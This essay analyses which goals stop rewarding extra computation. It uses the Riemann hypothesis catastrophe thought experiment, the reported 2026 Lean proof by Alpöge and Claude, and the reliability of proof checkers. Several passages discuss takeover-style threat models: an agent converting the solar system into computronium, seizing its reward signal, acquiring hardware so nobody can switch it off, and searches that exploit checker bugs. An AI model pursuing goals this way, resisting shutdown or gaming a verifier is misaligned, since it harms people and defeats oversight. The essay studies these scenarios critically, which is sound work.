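# Which intellectual goals stop rewarding more computation, and which never do

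## What it means for a goal to stop rewarding computation

The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence. People ask a very capable machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and the machine turns the solar system into computing hardware to help it find a proof, killing everyone in the process. Writers on AI risk usually tell the story to warn about carelessly chosen goals. The story also rests on the assumption that a machine with this goal could use a solar system's worth of computation. That is plausible for some goals and plainly false for others. For example, one computer is enough to find out whether 91 is a prime number.

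The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the primes. Science News' *Here’s why we care about attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis* explains the hypothesis as the claim that certain zeros of the function, the points where its value is zero, all lie along one line. If they do, mathematicians learn a good deal about how many primes there are below a given number. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute promised a million dollars for a solution, as Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* recounts. A proof came in November 2026, with AI's help.

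### Where the story comes from

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, seems to have told this story first. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, credits him with suggesting that a program for solving the Riemann hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes a larger disaster, in which the machine converts the whole solar system into computronium, matter arranged to compute as well as possible. Yudkowsky recalled hearing this version from Minsky in slightly different words. LessWrong's wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly" originates with Minsky.

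Yudkowsky was interested in how goals nest inside one another. A request for a proof is normally a means to something else, such as satisfying the person who asked. A machine that destroys that person in order to answer has defeated the purpose of answering, an error that Yudkowsky called a "subgoal stomp" and compared to putting on shoes before socks. The machine might do this because it did not look far enough ahead, though Yudkowsky thought this unlikely in anything clever enough to dismantle planets. It might also do this because someone made the proof its only final goal. It would then lack the context that any human would supply, which is that somebody has to be there to receive the answer and that nobody wants it "badly enough to kill six billion people to get it". Yudkowsky thought that building such a machine would take extreme recklessness.

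Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) placed the story in a wider class called "infrastructure profusion". In a summary of the passage for the IEET, a technology ethics think tank, John Danaher describes an agent with a seemingly innocent goal that transforms large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for pursuing it. He reports three of Bostrom's examples: an agent that maximises its own reward signal, one that maximises the number of paperclips, and one that turns the solar system into computronium to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis.

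These versions use different verbs, and the choice affects whether the machine can finish. Yudkowsky's machine has to "solve" the hypothesis, Bostrom's, in Danaher's paraphrase, has to "evaluate" it, and the one in the LessWrong entry has to "prove" it. A disproof would count as solving or evaluating the hypothesis, so an answer either way finishes the job. But a machine told to prove a false statement could search forever, because there would be no proof to find. The events of 2026 removed that worry for this problem, but it remains for any conjecture that is still open.

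None of the versions estimates how much the extra hardware would help. A single data centre might have been enough to find the proof, in which case the rest of the solar system would have added little but speed. A paperclip maker, by contrast, can turn every further ton of matter into more paperclips. In *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace began to answer which goals give an agent a reason to want that much computation. Grace wrote that short time horizons, and goals that take few resources to fulfil, make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable than direct work on the problem. Grace also asked readers to find a way of requesting ten paperclips without asking for the universe to be used up for slightly better odds of success.

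### The terms

An *objective* is what someone asks an agent to achieve, together with the rule that scores the result. "Prove the hypothesis", with full marks for any valid proof and none otherwise, is therefore a different objective from "find the shortest proof", although both involve the same mathematics. An agent that has found a valid proof has achieved the first objective but may have made little progress on the second.

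The *return curve* is the expected score as a function of the computation spent. The score is an expected one because search is partly luck, and two identical runs may find an answer at very different times. An objective *saturates* if, beyond some point, further computation adds nothing or almost nothing to the score. Its *ceiling* is the best score attainable with any amount of computation, whether or not anyone knows what that score is. When lower scores are better, as with a measure of error (a "loss"), the ceiling is the lowest attainable score.

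The *price of compute* is what one more unit of computation costs, measured in the objective's own units of value. The *demand for compute* is how much computation an agent would choose to use on the objective at a given price. Roughly, the agent keeps buying as long as the next unit adds more to the expected score than its price.

Yudkowsky's remark about six billion people is about what an agent gives up by turning them into hardware. Someone who wants a theorem and also wants neighbours would lose far too much by doing this. A machine whose only goal is the proof values people and oceans only for what they contribute to the proof, so it gives up almost nothing by converting them. It does still have some reason to hold back, because building hardware takes effort that could go into the mathematics and may provoke someone to shut it down. Since these drawbacks are small, how much computation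 the machine seeks depends almost entirely on how the benefit of adding more changes as it grows.

A *finishing condition* is a state, recognisable when reached, in which the objective is fully achieved. Yudkowsky described a similar idea, the "once-off goal", which no later event can undo once the agent has fulfilled it. Finding a proof is a once-off goal, but keeping a copy of it safe is not, because a fire could always destroy the copy later. Yudkowsky pointed out that the usual argument for expecting an agent to preserve itself depends on the agent having goals that need constant upkeep or can always be fulfilled a little more. An agent whose only goal is once-off has no reason to keep existing after fulfilling it.

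It is less clear what such an agent would do next. Every action has zero value to it, and Yudkowsky thought it might become inactive, fixate on some leftover subgoal, or act at random. So a finished goal removes the reason for further computation, but whether the machine stops depends on how its designers built it.

A *certificate* is an object, such as a formal proof, that lets a checker confirm a result with far less computation than finding it takes. For example, factoring 8,633 by trying each prime in turn takes 24 divisions, but confirming the factors 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. Certificates are the most common way for an agent to learn that it has finished.

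### Three shapes of return curve

Suppose that each unit of computation has a one in ten chance of producing a proof, and that a valid proof scores 100 and anything else scores zero. An agent that sets aside ten units has a 65 per cent chance of success, so its expected score is 65. With a hundred units, success is almost certain. But the goal ends once the agent has a proof, so the agent stops there, after about ten units on average, even if it had a thousand available.

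Some scores keep rising towards a ceiling but never reach it. If a score equals 100 minus 100 divided by the number of units of computation used, ten units earn 90 points, a hundred earn 99 and a thousand earn 99.9. Each tenfold increase closes nine-tenths of the remaining gap. When the agent stops depends on the smallest gain that justifies using another unit. If that gain is a hundredth of a point, the agent stops at about a hundred units. If it falls to a ten-thousandth of a point, the agent continues to about a thousand units and gains another nine-tenths of a point.

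A score can grow without limit at a steady rate, as when an agent earns one point for every item it produces and each item takes one unit of computation. The agent should keep computing indefinitely if each unit uses resources worth less than one point, and should never start if they are worth more. A score can also grow without limit but more and more slowly. If every doubling of computation adds one point, a thousand units earn only about ten points, and the thousandth unit adds slightly more than a thousandth of a point.

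| Units spent | Goal that ends (expected score) | Score that creeps towards 100 | One point per unit | One point per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 65 | 90 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 99.997 | 99 | 100 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | just under 100 | 99.9 | 1,000 | 10.0 |

An unlimited score therefore does not imply unlimited demand for computation. If each unit of computation subtracts a hundredth of a point, the agent that earns a point per doubling stops after about 144 units, not far from the 100 or so at which an agent on the creeping curve stops. When computation is free, a ceiling on the score does not necessarily limit demand either. More computation always raises the creeping score slightly, so the agent has no reason to stop. Of the curves in the table, only the goal that ends leaves free computation unused. The almost worthless planets of the thought experiment are therefore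 a harder test than they first appear, because the machine's goal must have a maximum that the machine can reach, and the machine must then stop.

Bostrom's examples of infrastructure profusion differ in whether their goals stop rewarding computation. A paperclip maximizer can keep increasing its count until it runs out of matter, while the task of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis ends with an answer. Danaher describes the reward-seeking agent's goal as the "time-discounted integral" of future reward, which is a running total in which later reward counts for less. If the signal can deliver at most one point a year, and each year counts for nine-tenths of the year before, the total can never exceed ten points. Once the agent has seized the signal and fixed it at full strength, more hardware can only improve the odds that it stays there. Its score gets closer and closer to the limit, and the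 danger is that the agent gives up so little by using more hardware to pursue the last small gain.

### A bounded score and a recognisable end

In the table, the columns for the goal that ends and the creeping score look much alike because both approach 100. But only the goal that ends has a moment when the agent has the proof and can see that it does, which a table of expected scores cannot show.

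Whether a score is bounded is a separate question from whether the agent can tell that it has reached the bound, though discussions of "limited" goals tend to confuse the two. Opening a four-digit lock and finding the heaviest stone on a beach both have bounded scores, since a lock can be no more than open and some stone is the heaviest. Someone trying the lock's 10,000 combinations knows to stop when it opens. Someone looking for the stone may pick it up in the first minute and keep searching until dark, because they have no sign that it is the heaviest.

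The difference affects the demand for compute. A return curve is an expectation, so it depends on what the agent knows as well as on what is true. Further searching cannot improve the stone hunter's result, but the hunter doesn't know that. A heavier stone might lie under the next patch of seaweed, so the expected return on another hour is above zero. Better information can end the search sooner. If a reliable survey shows that no stone on the beach weighs more than 40 kilograms, and scales show that the hunter's stone weighs 40, the two results together serve as a certificate, and the hunter can stop searching.

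Sometimes an argument about the task can replace the survey. An agent guessing the flips of a fair coin can expect to get at most half of them right, and it needs no computation to reach that ceiling. An agent that knows the coin is fair has no reason to compute further, but one that only suspects it may use a lot of computation looking for patterns, even though its ceiling is the same. For some searches, nobody can say beforehand whether an end exists. Someone looking for a counterexample to a conjecture will recognise one on sight, but if the conjecture is true, the search never ends, and a long run of failures does not show whether it is true.

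Bostrom doubts that even a simple, countable goal gives an agent a clear stopping point, since the agent can always assign some tiny probability to having miscounted. The agent may be unsure whether it has finished, but its score still has the same upper bound. How much computation this uncertainty could justify depends on the resources checking takes and how much uncertainty a check can remove.

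Eight goals serve as test cases: proving the Riemann hypothesis, rechecking the proof, dividing agents among the Millennium Prize Problems, computing the busy beaver function (which grows faster than any function a program can compute), finding shortest tours and record constructions, predicting text, forecasting events, and computing the digits of π. Each has a scoring rule definite enough to compare results with the computation spent. Some goals have an endpoint that can be checked, others have a score whose ceiling nobody can locate, and one is a count of output that has no ceiling.

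## Proving the Riemann hypothesis: a goal that ends when a checker accepts

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. He published it without a paper, as code in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write arguments so precisely that a computer can check every step. Several checking programs accepted the proof within a day. The goal that Minsky gave his imaginary machine has now been reached, and there is a fairly good record of how much work it took to recognise that.

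### The statement

For a number *s* greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* and so on. At *s* = 2 it is about 1.645. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to the complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and can be pictured as points on a plane. The extended function is zero at every negative even number, and mathematicians call these zeros trivial because they are easy to find. The hypothesis is that all the remaining zeros have real part 1/2, which puts them on one vertical line.

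The positions of the zeros determine how regularly the primes thin out. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the logarithmic integral, a standard formula, estimates 78,628, an error of 130. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, describes the hypothesis as giving the best possible control over such errors. If it is true, the error is at most roughly the square root of the number one counts up to (1,000 here), multiplied by a slowly growing factor.

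Mathlib, the library of mathematics that volunteers have built for Lean, already contained a formal version under the name `RiemannHypothesis`. In ordinary mathematical notation, with ζ for the zeta function, it amounts to this:

```
for all s in ℂ:  if ζ(s) = 0 and s ∉ {−2, −4, −6, …} and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = 1/2
```

In Mathlib, the hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The condition about 1 is a technicality. The zeta function has no finite value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary value, and the condition keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis.

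Proving the Riemann hypothesis is an unusually clear-cut objective. A text scores 100 if Lean accepts it as a proof of exactly that proposition from Lean's three standard axioms, and zero otherwise. Elegance and partial progress earn no points.

### Why finding costs more than checking

In principle, a program could search for a proof by writing out every possible text, shortest first, and submitting each one to the checker. If a proof exists, the program will eventually reach it, though no general formula gives an upper limit on its length.

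Checking a proof takes little computation because the checker only follows steps that someone else has chosen. If a proof has 20 steps, the checker examines 20 moves. A searcher with ten plausible moves at each step, who picks at random and learns only at the end whether the whole sequence worked, faces 10^20 sequences. A searcher who picks the right move half the time needs about a million attempts on average, and one who is right nine times in ten needs about eight. Better judgement can therefore replace an enormous amount of hardware. The thought experiment leaves this out, because its machine responds to a hard problem by building a bigger computer.

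Intermediate results also help. If a searcher knows what each of the 20 steps should establish, it can check them one at a time, and even random guessing then takes at most 200 tries. But it is hard to know which intermediate results to aim for, because the checker accepts true lemmas whether or not they are useful.

In any single run, the score is zero until the checker accepts a proof, then stays at 100. The return curve defined earlier is smoother only because it averages over all the amounts of computation at which the jump might happen. If an agent knew exactly how much computation the proof would take, its curve would have the same single step, and it would use either that much computation or none.

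Anthropic reported that in an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude could not resolve it but arrived at a new mathematical result as an unintended by-product. Two of the company's mathematicians, including Alpöge, studied the work, and Claude and another employee turned it into a Lean proof. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the attempt scores zero despite the computation it used, because the new result does not resolve the hypothesis.

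The flat part also gives little warning of the jump. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects forecasts made before the announcement. In July, users of the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and shortly before the announcement they expected one around 2035. Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05 per cent. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Some of the Metaculus numbers were probably stale, as Mowshowitz points out, but nobody seems to have been close. An agent in the middle of the search would have had better information than these forecasters, since it could see its own lemmas accumulating, but its score would have been no better a guide than their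 forecasts.

### Seventeen million lines, checked in minutes

The proof has about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 modules, which are files that Lean compiles separately. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, says this is seven times the size of Mathlib. Only 6.6 per cent of the code is needed for the final argument. The rest builds tools, many of them established mathematical theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. The code proves five theorems, one of which extends the hypothesis from the zeta function to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

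Before most of the checkers can read a proof, Lean has to compile the source code and export it as one long file of elementary steps. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes that 61.57-gigabyte file and a log of the checks Sutherland ran at MIT on the day of the announcement. A checker called con-leche accepted the file in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, or simultaneous streams of instructions. Nanoda, which other programmers wrote independently in another language, took 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 threads. The faster check used about 3.5 thread-hours and the slower one about 37. Anyone with around 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche run.

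Starting from the source code takes longer. Jay reports that compiling the original took 21 hours on a high-end rented server. Later checkers can skip that stage by using Sutherland's export, which dozens of people reproduced by compiling the code themselves. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct. They had used two tools to confirm that the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code was Mathlib's own version of the hypothesis and not an easier statement with the same name. They had also run other checkers besides the two timed above, to guard against a flaw in any one of them.

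The amount of computation used to find the proof is much harder to determine. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a blog post from the day of the announcement, argues that computing power was central to the result and complains that Alpöge had not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. Neither he nor the company appears to have given a figure since.

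Alpöge published a timeline, which Mowshowitz summarises. It starts on 6 October, with an idea that OpenAI had just released, and ends 41 days later, on 16 November, with the generalised hypothesis. A search running for those 41 days on a 64-thread machine the size of Sutherland's would have used about 18,000 times as much computation as the con-leche check. It would also have lasted 47 times as long as the 21-hour compilation. The real search surely had far more hardware available, although the dates record when ideas arrived and not how long any machine ran. They also leave out the human contribution. Alpöge had prepared for the problem since his student days, and by his account he steered the work towards the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

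So the jump came at an unknown point on the curve, below the total computing power that one company could spare in the autumn of 2026. That upper limit is loose, but it is far below the computing power a solar system could provide.

### How other wordings reopen the goal

Once the checker accepts a proof, a second one is worth nothing under the original rule. Hours after Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a manuscript of more than 900 pages that the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on without AI. Mowshowitz notes that Masullo considers it far from ready. Even if Masullo completes it, an agent that wanted only *a* proof would have no use for it. Many mathematicians would, because they want more than a proof, and small changes to the wording of the goal would cover several of the things they want.

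While the hypothesis was open, a disproof would also have ended the search for a proof. A computer could have confirmed a zero off the critical line by calculating with rigorous bounds on rounding error. Suppose an agent receives 100 points for reaching its goal, is 95 per cent sure that a proof exists, and otherwise expects a refutation. Its expected score is at most 95 if the goal is to prove the hypothesis, however much it computes, but can reach 100 if the goal is to prove or refute it.

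The wordings also differ in what the agent does after repeated failure. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each unit of computation has a one in ten chance of finding a proof if there is one. After 50 failures, an agent instructed only to prove the hypothesis should put the chance that a proof exists at about 9 per cent, so another unit has less than a 1 per cent chance of success. If computation has a significant price, the agent gives up. If computation is free, it keeps searching indefinitely, even though it believes there is probably no proof. The broader wording lets the agent look for a counterexample instead, but the search may still never end, because a statement can be true and have no proof from the axioms in use.

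**"Find the shortest proof."** Within days, volunteers started a project to trim the code. Jay reports that automatic tools helped little. Deleting everything that the final theorems did not use removed only about 8 per cent of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic posted a complete rewrite, made with colleagues and Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, and builds in one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the compact edition passed every check he ran at the University of Waterloo and proves the same five theorems.

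Nobody knows whether Sernau's 76,000-line proof is the shortest. Checking that a shorter version is a proof takes little computation, but the check doesn't show that no shorter one exists. A shortest proof must exist, because only finitely many texts are shorter than Sernau's, but there are far too many to rule out one by one. At 50 characters a line and 100 possible symbols, the number of texts as long as Sernau's has more than seven million digits. Someone might find an argument that no proof can be much shorter, but such arguments are rare. Without one, the agent, like the stone hunter on the beach, can't tell whether there is something better left to find.

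The rewrite removed about 17 million lines, and all future rewrites together can remove at most 76,000. An agent with free computation will keep going, but one that pays for its computation will probably stop before long if each line saved is worth the same.

The proof's length also depends on which lines are counted. Sernau's figure excludes comments and blank lines, which bring the file to 113,000 lines, and everything the proof uses from Mathlib. Moving the supporting theories into Mathlib would shorten the proof without any new mathematics. If the theorem itself were added to Mathlib, the proof would be a one-line citation. Anyone who sets this goal therefore has to specify first what the library contains.

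**"Explain it to people."** Alpöge also had a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which he called unreadable and did not post. He said its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than one half must be either larger or smaller than one half. The prose presumably has much or all of the code's logical content, yet it explains almost nothing. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who said a few days after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

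Shortening helps up to a point, but Jay estimates from the ratio of pages to lines in the original that the compact edition would still come to just under 1,300 pages of mathematics. Rubinstein took a different approach and worked with Claude and two other AI systems to write a guide that covers only the zeta function, in the style of ordinary number theory. A 164-page draft appeared the day after the announcement and a 265-page draft the day after that. The longer draft still rests on 13 numbered hypotheses that it does not prove, and it relies on the Lean code for some steps. AI systems can evidently produce explanatory text very quickly, but no program can certify that a reader understands the theorem.

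In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prize, accepts that the announcement is historic but says mathematicians have yet to reach the "rigorous human understanding" it requires. It says the principles behind the prize rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, and that slow evaluation is valuable in itself. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* lists the main conditions: publication in a refereed journal or similar outlet, a wait of at least two years, and wide acceptance among mathematicians. The Poincaré conjecture is the only one of the seven problems to have earned a prize so far, and the award came more than seven years after Grigori Perelman posted his proof.

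An agent that wanted the prize would therefore have a one-shot goal again, with a committee in place of the checker. Extra computation could improve the exposition, answer questions and catch gaps, but it could not shorten the two-year wait, and it could help people read faster only up to a point. Most of the benefit would come early. The committee is also easier to fool than the checker, because a score based on acceptance rises as much when people wrongly believe they understand the proof as when they actually understand it.

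An agent told to make the explanation as clear as possible has no such stopping point. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao spoke of a result being "given its right proof rather than its first proof", and mathematicians can keep looking for the right proof of an old theorem for a very long time.

Proving any one generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis is a one-shot goal, but proving as many as possible has no end because mathematicians can always define new functions and ask where their zeros lie. When Alpöge announced the proof, he already had one generalisation and expected to reach another, the extended Riemann hypothesis, with more time.

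Generalisations are also hard to count. Multiplying the zeta function by two or three leaves its zeros unchanged, and the same is true for any other nonzero constant. If a machine earned a point for each such theorem, it could print millions of them with a small, fixed amount of computation each, and more computers would always raise its score. If it earned a point for each function instead, a single theorem in Alpöge's code would make the score infinite, because it covers all of the infinitely many Dirichlet L-functions, and more computation could not raise the score further. A sensible score therefore requires someone to judge which generalisations are interesting, which makes the objective depend on that person's taste.

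### The event beside the thought experiment

Williams compares the proof with Bostrom's story of the solar system being turned into computronium. Alpöge and Claude reached the same goal with the resources of one company, which continued to serve its customers, so a modest amount of computation by the story's standards was enough. The goal ended there. People did a great deal of computing after the announcement to recompile, trim and rewrite the proof, but they were pursuing other goals. A machine whose only goal was a valid proof would have had no reason to join them unless it doubted that the checkers were right.

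This does not settle how much computation such a machine would have sought, because it would have had to decide beforehand, when the forecasts pointed to 2035 or later. If it thought there was even a 1 per cent chance that its existing hardware would never find a proof, more hardware could raise its estimated chance of success by up to one percentage point, and the thought experiment assumes that it gives up almost nothing to get that hardware. A small computer can do the work of a large one if it runs for long enough, provided that nobody switches it off and nothing breaks. A machine with the power to take over planets might not leave those things to chance.

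Claude worked with a mathematician on hardware that Anthropic controlled and paid for, and no one had made the proof its only final goal. The episode is good evidence about the problem, but much weaker evidence about what an unconstrained agent with a single goal would do before it found the answer.

Yudkowsky, who wrote down the solar-system version of the story in 2001, was not reassured by the outcome. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, he called the hypothesis the result most often named in advance as a warning sign, and compared the proof to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of partly enriched uranium. He worried that the methods should carry over to anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at building AI. Williams thinks this may be right, but also that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

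If Yudkowsky is right, the checker, which takes little computation to run, has two opposing effects. It lets an agent see that it has finished, which limits how much computation this one goal can use. It also lets developers score millions of attempts automatically and train the next model on the ones that succeed, and they can keep using more computation for this long after any particular theorem is proved.

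## Rechecking a finished proof: whether remaining doubt keeps the demand alive

Several programs accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but programs have bugs and computers sometimes misread their own memory, so there is still a small chance that the proof is wrong. *Residual doubt* is the probability that a goal which looks achieved has not been. The main objection to calling any goal finished is based on this doubt. An agent that maximises its probability of success can nearly always raise that probability a little by checking again, so it never has a reason to stop.

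In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that remaining doubt could keep an agent working after it has finished its task. His example is an agent told to make exactly one million paperclips. It stops making them at a million, since extras would spoil the result, but it can keep recounting them and inspecting each one for defects. It can also build unlimited computronium to think harder about whether it has overlooked some obscure way of failing. Bostrom thinks the agent might always expect a better result from continuing than from stopping, because it can never rule out that it hallucinated the paperclips.

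Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, discussed a scene from the film *Fantasia* in his 2017 talk *Ensuring Smarter-Than-Human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and it floods the workshop. Soares supposed that the broom scores one if the cauldron is full and zero if it is not. Even when it is 99.9 per cent sure of success, a broom with resources to spare will look for ways to raise that figure. Soares blamed the flood partly on what the score left out, such as the state of the floor, and partly on the instruction to maximise the expected score.

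Both stories show that the agent has some reason to continue, but not how strong that reason is. For a proof, its strength is fairly easy to estimate.

### How many checks are worth buying

Suppose a valid proof is worth 100 points and a newly found proof has a 10 per cent chance of containing an error. Each independent check catches nine-tenths of the remaining errors, and the agent can repair any error it finds. The first check raises the expected score from 90 to 99, the second to 99.9 and the third to 99.99. If each check uses computation worth 0.001 points, the agent runs four, because a fifth would add only 0.0009.

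In general, if the proof is worth *V*, the initial doubt is *p* and a check costs *c*, the *n*th check adds 0.9*pV* divided by 10^(*n*−1). The number worth buying is therefore

```
n = 1 + log₁₀(0.9 · p · V / c),  rounded down
```

or zero if that comes out below one. Because of the logarithm, making checks a million times cheaper adds only six more of them. An agent that valued the proof at 10^30 times the price of a check would buy 29. At the speed of the con-leche run described earlier, that is about an hour and a half of work for one large computer.

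An agent with weaker checks runs more of them, though not many more. If each check catches only half of the remaining errors, the agent in the first example runs 13 instead of four.

The assumption about repairs matters more. Checking a proof does not change whether it is valid. It raises the expected score only because an agent that finds an error can repair the proof or look for another, just as a paperclip maker that counts 999,999 paperclips can make one more. An agent that could do neither would gain nothing from checking, even if it strongly doubted the proof.

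If checking uses up nothing the agent values, the agent never stops, because even the twenty-first check adds something, though less than a billionth of a billionth of a point. But one computer could repeat the check forever, so, as in the search for the proof, the agent would want a second computer only if it feared interruption or was in a hurry.

### Errors that every checker shares

The formula assumes that checks miss errors independently of one another, but real checks rarely do. Running the same program twice on the same file can expose a hardware fault, but a bug in the program will produce the same wrong answer both times. A second program, written by someone else, may catch that bug. But it will still accept a proof of the wrong statement, and if the logic itself is flawed, it will apply the same flawed rules.

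Suppose there is a 0.01 per cent chance of an error that every checker shares, in addition to the 10 per cent chance of an ordinary error.

| Checks of the same kind | Doubt without shared error | Doubt with shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10.01% |
| 1 | 1% | 1.01% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.001% | 0.011% |
| 5 | 0.0001% | 0.0101% |

After five checks, almost all the remaining doubt comes from errors that every check of the same kind would miss. A different kind of check that caught nine-tenths of those errors would remove a hundred times as much doubt as a sixth check of the old kind.

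Which errors count depends on how the objective is defined. If a text scores 100 whenever Lean accepts it, a false proof that Lean accepts because of a bug also scores 100. If the text has to be a valid proof, such bugs matter, but a misprint in the statement does not, as long as the agent proved what was printed. All of these errors count as failures only if the objective refers to what mathematicians meant.

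### The four criteria

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, appeared eight days before the Riemann announcement. It set out four questions to ask about a Lean proof, particularly one that an AI wrote: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. The Lean and Mathlib communities used these as criteria for the Riemann proof and declared all four satisfied.

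Extra hardware helps least with doubt about whether a formal statement says what was intended. The Xena post gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The attempt uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. A competent reader would notice this error. But when the AI company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem that lists the building blocks of finite symmetry, the formal statement relied on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

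The Riemann hypothesis is in a much better position because its formal statement is short and experts had vetted it in Mathlib before there was a proof. The second and third criteria are mechanical, and the repeated compilations and comparisons described earlier check them.

For the fourth criterion, the communities ran Lean's official checker, the kernel, and several others. According to Sutherland's log from the first day, one checker, lean4lean, hit its step limit on five of the 175,187 modules and accepted them when he raised the limit. Older versions of two others did not check the file because it used a feature they did not support, but a newer version of one of them accepted it. The extra checks exposed limits in the checkers but found no error in the proof.

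### What the checkers got wrong in 2026

The checkers' record in 2026 gives some reason for caution. In July, Lean's developers released two fixes within a week for bugs that could make the kernel accept a false theorem. Patrick Hulin found one with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). The other came to light when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report, according to Lean's creator (de Moura, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, 2026).

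The false disproof had also passed a version of nanoda, an independently written checker, that was about a week old, even though the two programs had unrelated bugs. If each program accepted one false proof in a thousand, and the failures were independent, both would accept only one in a million. That is a fair estimate for honest mistakes, but a search that tries a great many texts and keeps whatever passes is likely to find a false proof that both accept. How much a second checker reduces doubt therefore depends partly on how the proof was produced.

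Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones and recommends running several independent checkers on them. The danger may be smaller than this suggests, since Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. An agent aiming for a valid proof would also gain nothing from an invalid one, though a careless search could still produce one by accident.

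A third checker might not have helped. Lean4lean had the same bug as the kernel because its author had carried over the relevant part of the kernel's code.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public testing site, shows how far proof checkers' errors overlap. Its current round tests 36 checkers on a suite that includes 97 invalid proofs. Nine checkers accept at least one invalid proof, making 29 such mistakes in total. Six of them accept the same invalid proof, whereas if the mistakes were scattered at random, very few proofs would be accepted by more than two checkers. The names of some of the six suggest a common origin, so the 36 checkers provide far fewer than 36 independent checks.

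None of the nine checkers is named in the published checks of the Riemann proof. That is reassuring about known errors, but a checker's developers can see the tests and fix whatever fails, so a good score is weaker evidence about errors that nobody has thought to test for.

### A checker with its own proof

In response to the bugs, Joachim Breitner, a developer at the organisation that maintains Lean, supervised Claude in writing a proof checker called con-leche. Claude also wrote a formal proof that anything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Roughly, if set theory is consistent, con-leche's algorithm cannot accept a proof of a contradiction. This guarantee covers every possible input, whereas testing a checker on 97 invalid proofs rules out only 97 mistakes. Con-leche also takes little computation to run. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*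 (de Moura, 2026) reports that it checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

Some doubt remains, because a bug in the official kernel could have led it to accept a faulty proof about con-leche. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could also be faulty. Breitner used AI to translate the checker into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two languages' tools are unlikely to share a fault. The Riemann proof is also accepted by nanoda, which programmer Chris Bailey wrote. This helps address the worry some might have that Claude helped produce both con-leche and the Riemann proof.

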